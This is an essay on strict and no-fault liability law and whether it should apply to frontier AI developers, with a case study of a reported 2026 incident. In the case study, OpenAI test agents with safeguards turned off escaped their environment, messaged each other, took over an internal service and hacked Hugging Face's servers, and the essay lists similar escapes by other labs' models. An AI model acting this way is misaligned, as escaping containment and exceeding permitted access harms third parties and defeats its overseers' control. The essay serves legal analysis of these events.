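# No-fault liability for lawful but hazardous activities, and its use for frontier AI

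## What liability without fault is, and why fault can fall short

No-fault liability is a duty to pay for harm even without proof that the payer did anything wrong. Many legal systems reserve it for activities that are lawful and useful but can do great damage even when done carefully, such as launching rockets, carrying crude oil by sea or running nuclear reactors. Lawyers and legislators now argue over whether it should also apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

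Tort law, under which people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it, ordinarily requires fault. Everyone owes others a general duty of reasonable care, and someone who sues in negligence must show that the defendant breached this duty and that the breach caused the harm. The duty needs no special statute, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that it already binds AI developers. To decide what care was reasonable, courts broadly weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: a precaution is due if its burden B is less than PL, where L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution lowers its probability.

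### A scale of defences

The kinds of liability differ in what a defendant can still plead once the harm and its cause are plain. Under negligence, "I took reasonable care" is a complete answer. Under strict liability that answer is gone, though some defences remain, chiefly the victim's own carelessness. Under absolute liability almost none do. (Statutes and treaties use "strict" and "absolute" loosely, so it is safer to read the list of defences than the label.)

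At the far end of the scale there may be no defendant. A compensation fund, usually raised by a levy on an industry, can pay victims directly. Its administrators need only check that the harm occurred and falls within a covered category (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The American vaccine injury programme works this way and has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. New Zealand went furthest in 1974, when it replaced the right to sue for personal injury with a general accident scheme. The term "no-fault regime" covers the whole range beyond negligence, whether the money comes from a liable party, a fund or both.

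Product liability is hard to place on this scale because the claimant has to show that the product was defective, even though the liability is often called strict. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects the whole product line, and to find one a court will often weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Liability for an activity doesn't require a defect, so a blasting firm whose blast brings down a wall has to pay even if nothing was wrong with the dynamite.

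This matters for AI because a model that does harm may be exactly what its maker built, with every copy the same. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), therefore treats such a malfunction as a question of design. He also says product liability has limited reach when a developer uses a model inside its own firm. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, but the courts' most common answer was that it is not unless it comes inside a physical product.

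### Three meanings of "no rule was broken"

After an accident the phrase "no rule was broken" can describe three quite different situations.

There may have been no statute, regulation or settled standard that addressed what the developer did. The general duty of care still applies, but a court has to work out what reasonable care meant in a field without benchmarks, and Haykel names the lack of clear AI standards as a major barrier to finding fault. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that reasonable care would only require developers to adopt well-established safety practices. If nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably safe, a developer can follow every established practice and still release something dangerous.

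A firm may instead have obeyed the regulations. In American law, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but by default it is not conclusive. A firm that met every regulation but ignored its industry's safety customs can still lose a negligence suit, unless the legislature has made compliance a defence. The case for strict liability is clearest when the firm's care really was reasonable, because the negligence claim then fails and the victim bears the loss.

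Fault can also fall short when a developer breached its duty of care but nobody can prove it. The evidence lies in the developer's records and in a model whose workings are opaque even to specialists. Strict liability would solve this, but smaller changes might too. Haykel suggests that the developer should have to rebut a presumption of liability once a claimant shows an AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction itself when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. Both proposals keep fault as the test and change only who has to prove what, so difficulty of proof is not by itself a strong reason to abandon fault.

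The case for liability without fault is stronger if a fault rule discourages people from gathering evidence. A developer that studies its model's dangers and records them creates evidence that a future claimant could use against it. van der Merwe and colleagues list strict liability among the possible remedies, since a firm that must pay whether or not it was at fault has less to gain from ignorance. Ramakrishnan, writing alone two years later, thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of liability rule and wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate.

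However, strict liability does not help a claimant who cannot prove causation. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

### How carefully, and how much

The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) describes a limit of fault that would remain even if courts had perfect evidence and caught every breach. The harm an activity does depends on how carefully people carry it out each time (the care level) and on how much of it they do (the activity level), but negligence governs only the care level. A careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, and so has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip.

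For example, a firm might be considering one run of a hazardous process, such as a tanker voyage or the training of a model, that would earn it 35. Without precautions, the expected harm to outsiders (the probability of harm times its size) is 50. Precautions costing 10 would reduce this to 30, so they are worth taking. But even a careful run costs 10 + 30 = 40 in all and earns only 35, so it would be better if the run did not happen.

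| Rule | What the firm does | Firm's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs without care | 35 | 50 | −15 |
| Negligence | Runs with care | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Strict liability | Does not run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the firm spends 10 on care to avoid an expected liability of 50. It keeps 25 of the 35 the run earns, and other people bear the remaining expected harm of 30. Under strict liability, the firm would lose 5 on a careful run and 15 on a careless one, so it would not go ahead. Strict liability would still allow a run that earned 45. The firm would carry it out, with care, under either rule, and the only difference would be who bears the 30.

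In general, let *x* be the care level, *y* the activity level, *a*(*x*, *y*) the firm's benefit after the cost of care, and *l*(*x*) the expected harm per unit of activity. The best outcome for society maximizes *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y·l*(*x*). Under strict liability, this is also the firm's payoff. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care is not liable for the harm, so it maximizes only *a*(*x*, *y*).

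Shavell argues that courts don't treat too much activity as carelessness because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they rarely know enough to do so. The same problem arises with anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as, in one of his examples, a firm's research into safer technology. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) adds precautions that courts have trouble assessing, such as replacing an ageing crane before there is clear evidence that it needs replacing. Under strict liability, the firm weighs all of these itself, and the court needs to know only what the harm was and who caused it.

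There are two serious objections. One is that victims' behaviour also affects accidents. If drivers pay for all the harm, pedestrians who take due care have no financial reason to walk less along dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on both sides' care can get both activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. He noted that keeping negligence and taxing the injurer's activity would avoid the problem. The objection is weak for most of the hazards at issue here, because people who live near a reactor or under a rocket's flight path are doing little that anyone would want to discourage.

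The other objection, which has more force for AI, is that strict liability can stop activities that benefit people other than the firm. Suppose the run earns the firm 35 and also brings 10 of benefit to people who never pay for it. The run is then worth 45 and costs 40, so it should go ahead, but strict liability stops it. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence rests largely on this objection, since he thinks AI models produce large benefits that their developers cannot capture. Weil replies that governments can pay for such benefits directly, through grants or tax credits, without letting developers leave strangers to bear the harm. In this example, a subsidy of 10 would make the run worthwhile for the firm. The dispute is therefore about whether governments can identify the right benefits and pay roughly the right amount for them.

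### When the money runs out

So far we have assumed that the firm can pay for the harm it causes. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to cover the harm it may cause, so it has too little reason to avoid that harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the basic case of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. He also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

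Suppose the harm in the running example is a single disaster of 1,000, with a probability of 5% without care and 3% with it, which gives the same expected harms of 50 and 30. Suppose also that the firm owns 300, not counting what the run itself earns. Under strict liability, a careless run now costs the firm 15, which is 5% of 300. A careful run costs 19, which is 10 for the precautions plus 3% of 300. So the firm goes ahead with the run and skips the precautions. In this example, a strictly liable firm takes care only if it owns more than 500, and it gives up the run only if it owns more than about 833.

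Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care here. The firm with 300 can spend 10 to escape an expected bill of 15, so it takes the precautions, though it still carries on the activity. Shavell derived this result in general, because care eliminates liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. However, a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reaches the opposite ranking when precautions use money that would otherwise have gone to victims, whereas Shavell's model treated care as effort. Ramakrishnan nonetheless counts insolvency as a reason to prefer negligence for AI, where the worst harms could exceed any company's assets. At the least, strict liability for very large harms needs another measure to support it.

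Shavell goes through the candidates, and each has a flaw:

- Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay the expected harm in advance, through the premium, which corrects its decision whether to run. Its effect on care depends on the insurer. If the insurer can observe precautions and price them, the firm takes them. If not, a fully insured firm has even less reason to bother than one with its own 300 at stake.
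- A minimum level of assets keeps out the judgment-proof, but it also keeps out firms that could comfortably pay for the expected harm and merely lack the money for the worst case.
- Liability for parent companies or other connected parties helps if they have money and some control over the risk.
- Safety regulation can force precautions directly, as far as the regulator knows which ones to require. It leaves the activity level too high, because a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains.

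### The five parts of a regime

Every no-fault regime has to settle five matters, and regimes that look alike on one often differ on the others.

1. Who pays. It may be an operator, an owner, a manufacturer or a state. (A state can agree to pay for lawful acts, which is different from state responsibility, its duty to make good a breach of international law.) Some regimes use channelling: they direct all claims to one party and bar or discourage claims against everyone else.
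2. Which defences remain. This is the scale from strict to absolute.
3. How much. Liability may be unlimited, or there may be a liability cap, the most that the liable party must pay for one event.
4. What money stands behind it. Many regimes require compulsory cover, meaning insurance or other proof of funds before the activity begins.
5. Who pays the rest. Above the cap, or once the liable party is bankrupt, the money may come from a compensation fund or from taxpayers. If it comes from neither, the victims bear the loss.

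These choices interact, especially the cap and the incentive to be safe. If liability is capped at 300, the firm in the example acts as if it owned only 300. It goes ahead with the activity and skips the precautions, however rich it is. Compulsory insurance up to the cap would guarantee victims the first 300, but the firm would still skip the precautions unless the insurer monitored them or someone else required them. Weil objects on similar grounds to the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability statute of 1957. The Act limits what the industry owes, requires insurance up to that limit and leaves the public to bear any loss above it. He thinks this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people rather than to prevent the disaster. A compensation fund can also weaken the incentive. If every developer pays the same levy whatever its safety record, a careful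 one gains nothing by its care, and Haykel warns that firms may then spend too little on safety. The American oil spill fund addresses this by paying victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then pursuing the polluter for the money.

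## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing in-house got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The episode is a useful test of liability rules because nobody disputes that OpenAI's models did the harm, but experts disagree about whether OpenAI was careless. Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, has used it to argue that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. The known damage was modest and OpenAI could afford to pay for it, so the episode mainly tests the fault rule and provides little evidence about caps or compulsory insurance.

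### What happened and who paid

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own) a piece of software to break into. Some of the tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability. Agents that were stuck left the test environment, reached the internet and looked for answers on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, was also involved, with reduced safeguards.

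The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
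| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert on its own network and traces the intrusion to its models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was clean. The intrusion also harmed third parties. The agents took a private file from one Hugging Face user's account, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they had used four accounts on other companies' services.

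Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI later helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models' hacking skills. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The $100 million was for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, so it is not an estimate of the loss. Neither company appears to have published such an estimate, or to have announced a settlement or payment since. As far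 as outsiders can tell, Hugging Face has borne its own costs.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists similar incidents that AI companies have disclosed. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI admitted that its agents had taken over a German wiki to pass messages, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and got into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during tests, and Google revealed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

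### The computer-crime statute

The Trump administration has relied heavily on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that liability under current statutes would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports doubts among legal experts that those statutes are strong enough. What could Hugging Face have claimed?

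The most obvious basis for a claim by Hugging Face is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it and recover losses, including the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems. Those costs closely match what Hugging Face spent. The Act's intent requirement is an obstacle, though. Under one of its offences, an intruder is liable even for accidental damage, but only if the intruder meant to gain access without authorization.

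By OpenAI's account, no human carried out the intrusion. Soon after the disclosure, a lawyers' note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, identified this as the difficulty in applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the same acts would probably have fallen under the CFAA if a person had carried them out. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) was more cautious and treated OpenAI's legal exposure as an open question, while Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) said it was too early to determine whether anyone had broken the law. A victim cannot avoid the problem by alleging negligent software design, because the CFAA expressly excludes such suits.

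This result is odd compared with the law on employees. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to pass an internal test, OpenAI might well have had to pay damages, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. According to the evaluation group METR, some of the agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the law does not treat its apparent awareness of wrongdoing as anyone's intent.

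### AB 316 and the first lawsuit

California's own computer-crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. It too gives the computer's owner a right to compensation. Hugging Face has not used it, and TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue has made clear he is not suing.

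On 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the breach and that OpenAI broke California's hacking law. Because LASST doesn't own the breached computers, it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a claimant to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the claimed injury as dozens of hours of staff time diverted to briefing regulators and the public. That is a weak basis for a suit, and OpenAI will presumably challenge it. The company has called the case "completely without merit".

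LASST seeks an injunction against further unauthorized access but no damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face. But the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

The complaint relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rules out what might otherwise have been OpenAI's most natural defence. But AB 316 falls far short of strict liability, because the claimant must still prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

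AB 316 also probably doesn't help much with a statute that requires knowledge. When OpenAI replies that none of its people knew about the break-in, it is denying part of LASST's case, not pleading that the AI acted alone. LASST seems to have anticipated this reply. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports its allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness generally means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, but the published record does not establish that they suspected an attack on another company.

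### Product liability

A product liability claim by Hugging Face would not fail merely because it was never a customer for the models that attacked it. American product liability law has long covered bystanders, so a person hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the carmaker. The harder problem is that the models may not have been products. OpenAI kept the main model for internal research and never put it on the market. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version that took part ran without the usual safeguards and was not available to customers. OpenAI could therefore argue, with some justification, that no product it sells carried out the attack.

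The type of loss is another obstacle, and it affects negligence claims too. Courts often refuse compensation in tort for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Staff time and forensic bills may well count as purely financial, although Hugging Face could argue that a compromised server it had to rebuild is damaged property.

### Was OpenAI at fault?

That leaves negligence. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say most civil suits over rogue agents would probably depend on it. A claimant would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

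This is hard to prove from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face could not name the intruder until OpenAI came forward. Staff from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, but Redwood Research explains that the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. That scope was sensible for studying how the models behaved, but it omits the most important part of a negligence claim, which is what people at OpenAI knew in May and June and what they did about it.

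Public authorities may be able to obtain more information. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Park, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws (MLex, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A private claimant can also demand internal documents, but usually only after filing a suit.

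No specific safety rule settles the matter. California's SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets no minimum safety standards. LawAI thinks the breach probably didn't meet even the law's threshold for reporting an incident, which requires death, injury or at least a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The matter therefore depends on what reasonable care required, and experts disagree about that. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called the testing "totally normal", while Stephen Casper of Harvard thought it looked poorly contained and poorly monitored. Both spoke before OpenAI published its full account, and Saxe acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the set-up.

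OpenAI has a respectable defence. It had a reason to turn the safeguards off, because a test of hacking ability is uninformative if the model refuses to hack. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the test environment, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. After finding the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents then found another.

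The evidence on monitoring is less comfortable for OpenAI. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used this on many training runs but not on these tests. By its own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under Learned Hand's formula that looks bad, since extending a tool one already owns is a fairly cheap precaution. But the estimate is for the monitors OpenAI had in late August, and it had by then been improving them with the incident in mind. A court would need to know what the July version would have caught. (It would probably disregard OpenAI's later decision to monitor all such tests, because American rules of evidence generally keep out subsequent safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.)

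OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says "could have". A claimant's lawyer would probably emphasise the first wording, which comes close to admitting a breach of duty. OpenAI needs to explain why it decided on 27 June to let the run continue, and why it restarted testing on 7 July, two days after staff had found a serious compromise. It says the leaders handling the July response did not appreciate that agents were communicating with one another. That may be true, but the responders in June had already found such communication, and the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. If the warning never reached those leaders, that would be evidence of carelessness.

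Foreseeability is the other central issue. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites an 11 May paper on ExploitGym, co-written by OpenAI staff, which found that agents often strayed from the weakness they were assigned. GPT-5.5 used some other flaw in 90 of its 210 successes. I would not put much weight on this, because finding another way into test software is very different from attacking a stranger's company. OpenAI's own technical report provides better evidence. It records that on 13 and 26 May, agents in training runs used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion. But if anyone at the company noticed it at the time, harm to Hugging Face in particular was foreseeable. If OpenAI discovered it later, the claimant can rely only on the more general warning that agents were reaching the internet.

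The escapes at Anthropic and Google may also help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its rivals', but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. Based on what OpenAI has published, a negligence claim looks at least arguable, mostly because of the warnings it had before 7 July. If a developer had monitored its tests properly and received no such warnings, a new kind of escape could still surprise it, and the victim would have a much weaker claim.

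## Abnormally dangerous activities in national tort law

Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss when a careful developer causes harm. Common-law courts made an exception for certain dangerous activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the standard example, long before there were statutes on oil spills or nuclear power. Courts can extend this exception to other activities without new legislation. Much of the argument over strict liability for AI is about whether building or running a frontier model belongs in the same category.

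### A flooded mine and two American tests

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, who found disused mine shafts on the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, the water burst down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts, and the law did not make him liable for his contractors' negligence, but Fletcher still won. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), and Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean out of the ordinary.

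Liability under the rule was strict but not absolute, because a landowner could still plead an act of God, the victim's own fault or (as later cases established) the act of a stranger. English courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost her case because nothing had escaped from the factory's land. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

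American courts loosened the tie to land. Their usual guide is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of state law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1977, gives judges six factors to weigh in deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
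2. the likelihood that the harm will be great
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
4. the extent to which the activity is not in common usage
5. its unsuitability for the place where it happens
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, replaces this weighing with two requirements. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Where the activity takes place and its value to the community are no longer factors.

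Operators are strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their kittens, and the Washington Supreme Court refused strict liability because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. The doctrine mainly protects strangers to the activity, since under the Restatement (Third) people who come into contact with it to get some benefit cannot rely on strict liability. A person harmed by a chatbot they chose to use would therefore probably have to sue in negligence or product liability.

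### Dynamite in Brooklyn, acrylonitrile in Chicago

*Spano v Perini* (1969) shows the rule working as its supporters want. Contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn and wrecked it. The garage's owner did not try to prove negligence. An 1893 precedent required proof of fault unless the blast had thrown debris onto the neighbour's land, so he would have lost if New York's highest court had not overruled it. Nobody doubted that the blasting was lawful and the tunnel useful, and the judges considered only whether the blaster or the innocent neighbour should bear the cost.

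The best-known refusal to impose strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked at a switching yard in a Chicago suburb. The authorities evacuated nearby homes and ordered the railway that ran the yard to clean up the spill, which cost it $981,022.75. The railway sued the manufacturer and won on strict liability in the trial court.

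Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. Acrylonitrile does not corrode through a sound tank car. The outlet's lid was broken, so somebody had been careless in maintaining or inspecting it, and negligence law could deal with that. Strict liability would be useful if it led shippers to reduce the danger in ways that care could not, such as by sending chemicals around big cities, but the railway network runs through those cities and detours would lengthen the journeys. Posner also objected to the railway's focus on how hazardous the chemical was, writing that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities".

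Posner had to distinguish a Washington case, *Siegler v Kuhlman* (1972), in which a gasoline trailer broke loose and the resulting explosion killed a teenage driver. The Washington court imposed strict liability partly because such explosions destroy the evidence of what went wrong, whereas a chemical leak leaves the broken lid behind. AI accidents can resemble either case. A model running on its developer's computers usually leaves logs, but a copy running on a criminal's computer may leave no evidence.

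### India's absolute liability after Bhopal

India went much further than either Restatement. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. About a year later, oleum, a form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a factory in Delhi owned by the company Shriram and reportedly killed a lawyer. The Supreme Court was already hearing a petition about the factory from the environmental lawyer M.C. Mehta. In December 1986, in a judgment usually cited as *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), the court held that an enterprise in a hazardous industry owes the community an "absolute and non-delegable" duty to ensure that no harm results.

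In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, the Indian Supreme Court removed all the *Rylands* defences. This mattered because Union Carbide blamed Bhopal on sabotage by a worker, and under *Rylands* the act of a stranger can defeat a claim. Victims would also no longer have to show an escape from the defendant's land or a non-natural use of it. The Court tied compensation to the size of the enterprise, so that a larger and more prosperous company would pay more for the same accident. That goes beyond compensating victims for their losses and is closer to a fine. The Court reasoned that a company should accept the cost of accidents as a condition of profiting from a hazardous business, and that only the company has the resources to discover the dangers.

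The judgment helped victims less than its language suggests. The Supreme Court did not order Shriram to pay damages and left the injured to file their own suits. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal claims for $470 million in 1989, before any court had applied the new rule to them in a final judgment. In 1991 the Supreme Court questioned whether the rule was binding, but in 1996 it applied the rule to chemical companies that had poisoned the groundwater around a village in Rajasthan. Parliament passed the Public Liability Insurance Act in 1991, which required hazardous industries to buy insurance and pay quick relief without proof of fault, though the original sum for a death was only 25,000 rupees.

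If an Indian court classed frontier AI as a hazardous industry, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that a criminal had misused its model. American critics of strict liability for AI object to this outcome.

### Applying the tests to a frontier model

After *Indiana Harbor*, a claimant has to identify a specific activity, not just argue that AI is dangerous. Three candidates are training a model, using it inside the company (which includes testing it) and releasing it. A developer can release a model by giving customers access through its own servers or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to copy. The table gives a rough assessment of these activities under the six factors.

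| Factor | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm | Low, unless agents in training can reach the internet | Real, though the known harm is mostly to data | Depends on abilities and safeguards |
| Great harm | Unlikely before the model acts on anything outside | Possible if it can attack infrastructure | Possible, often through misuse |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Doubtful, since isolation is an option | Disputed | Most plausible for published weights, which nobody can recall |
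| Not in common usage | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Doubtful |
| Unsuitable place | Hardly applies | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| Danger outweighs value | Hard to show | Hard to show | Hardest to show |

The first three factors roughly correspond to the first requirement of the Restatement (Third). The known incidents are better evidence that models escape control than that they injure people. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four non-profits against five frontier AI companies, alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Even if all the allegations are true, nobody was physically hurt. Both Restatements concern injury to people and damage to property,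 so a model that shut down a hospital's equipment would fit the doctrine much better than one that copied a company's files.

Even frequent accidents would not show whether reasonable care could have prevented them. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is an awkward example for supporters of strict liability, because OpenAI had warnings beforehand. The stronger the negligence case against OpenAI, the more the intrusion resembles Posner's broken lid, a failure that reasonable care could have prevented. An escape from a well-isolated, well-monitored test would better support a claim for strict liability, because it would be evidence that the danger remains even when developers take reasonable care.

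The Restatement (Third) test also fits misuse poorly, because the risk must remain when *all* actors exercise reasonable care, and someone who uses a model to make a weapon does not. Read literally, the test covers the danger that a model will go wrong by itself but not the danger that a criminal will use it. American courts have generally taken this view of guns, on the ground that the danger comes from improper use, not from the sale itself. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, therefore overstates its case when the summary of its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives help with a bioweapon as an example of a risk the law has "always treated as abnormally dangerous".

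Whether an activity is in common usage is harder to decide than it looks. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon because they need so much computing power. That is convincing for training, which only a few companies can afford. But the commentary to the Restatement (Third) treats electricity lines and gas mains as in common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach most people's homes. A popular chatbot looks quite similar in this respect. The difficulty will probably grow, since Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including some outside the United States.

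The remaining two factors, place and value to the community, appear only in the older test. Place made sense as a factor for a reservoir above a mine, but it means little for software that can act anywhere. Value to the community favours the developer, especially after release, because a court would have to find that the dangers of a widely useful product outweigh its benefits. On current law, a developer would probably win most such cases. It would be most likely to lose if a very capable model, tested internally with its safeguards off, caused physical damage despite good containment.

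### The argument for extending the category

Weil accepts that a mechanical application of existing doctrine would probably not produce strict liability. He wants courts to extend the doctrine, mainly because of the activity-level argument that negligence leaves out the choice to engage in a risky activity. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of Weil running someone over with his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil thinks a court would likewise ask whether an AI developer had done the standard tests, but not whether it should have trained and deployed a poorly understood system at all. His 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, also argues that when a failure comes from emergent behaviour that current science cannot prevent, there is no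 precaution that a court could fault the developer for omitting.

Ramakrishnan replies that this misdescribes the law. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground could not host cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play cricket there. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim that a company should never have marketed a diet drug. Courts excuse drivers from justifying each journey because driving is socially accepted, but there is no such acceptance of releasing a system that might behave dangerously in ways its maker cannot predict. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

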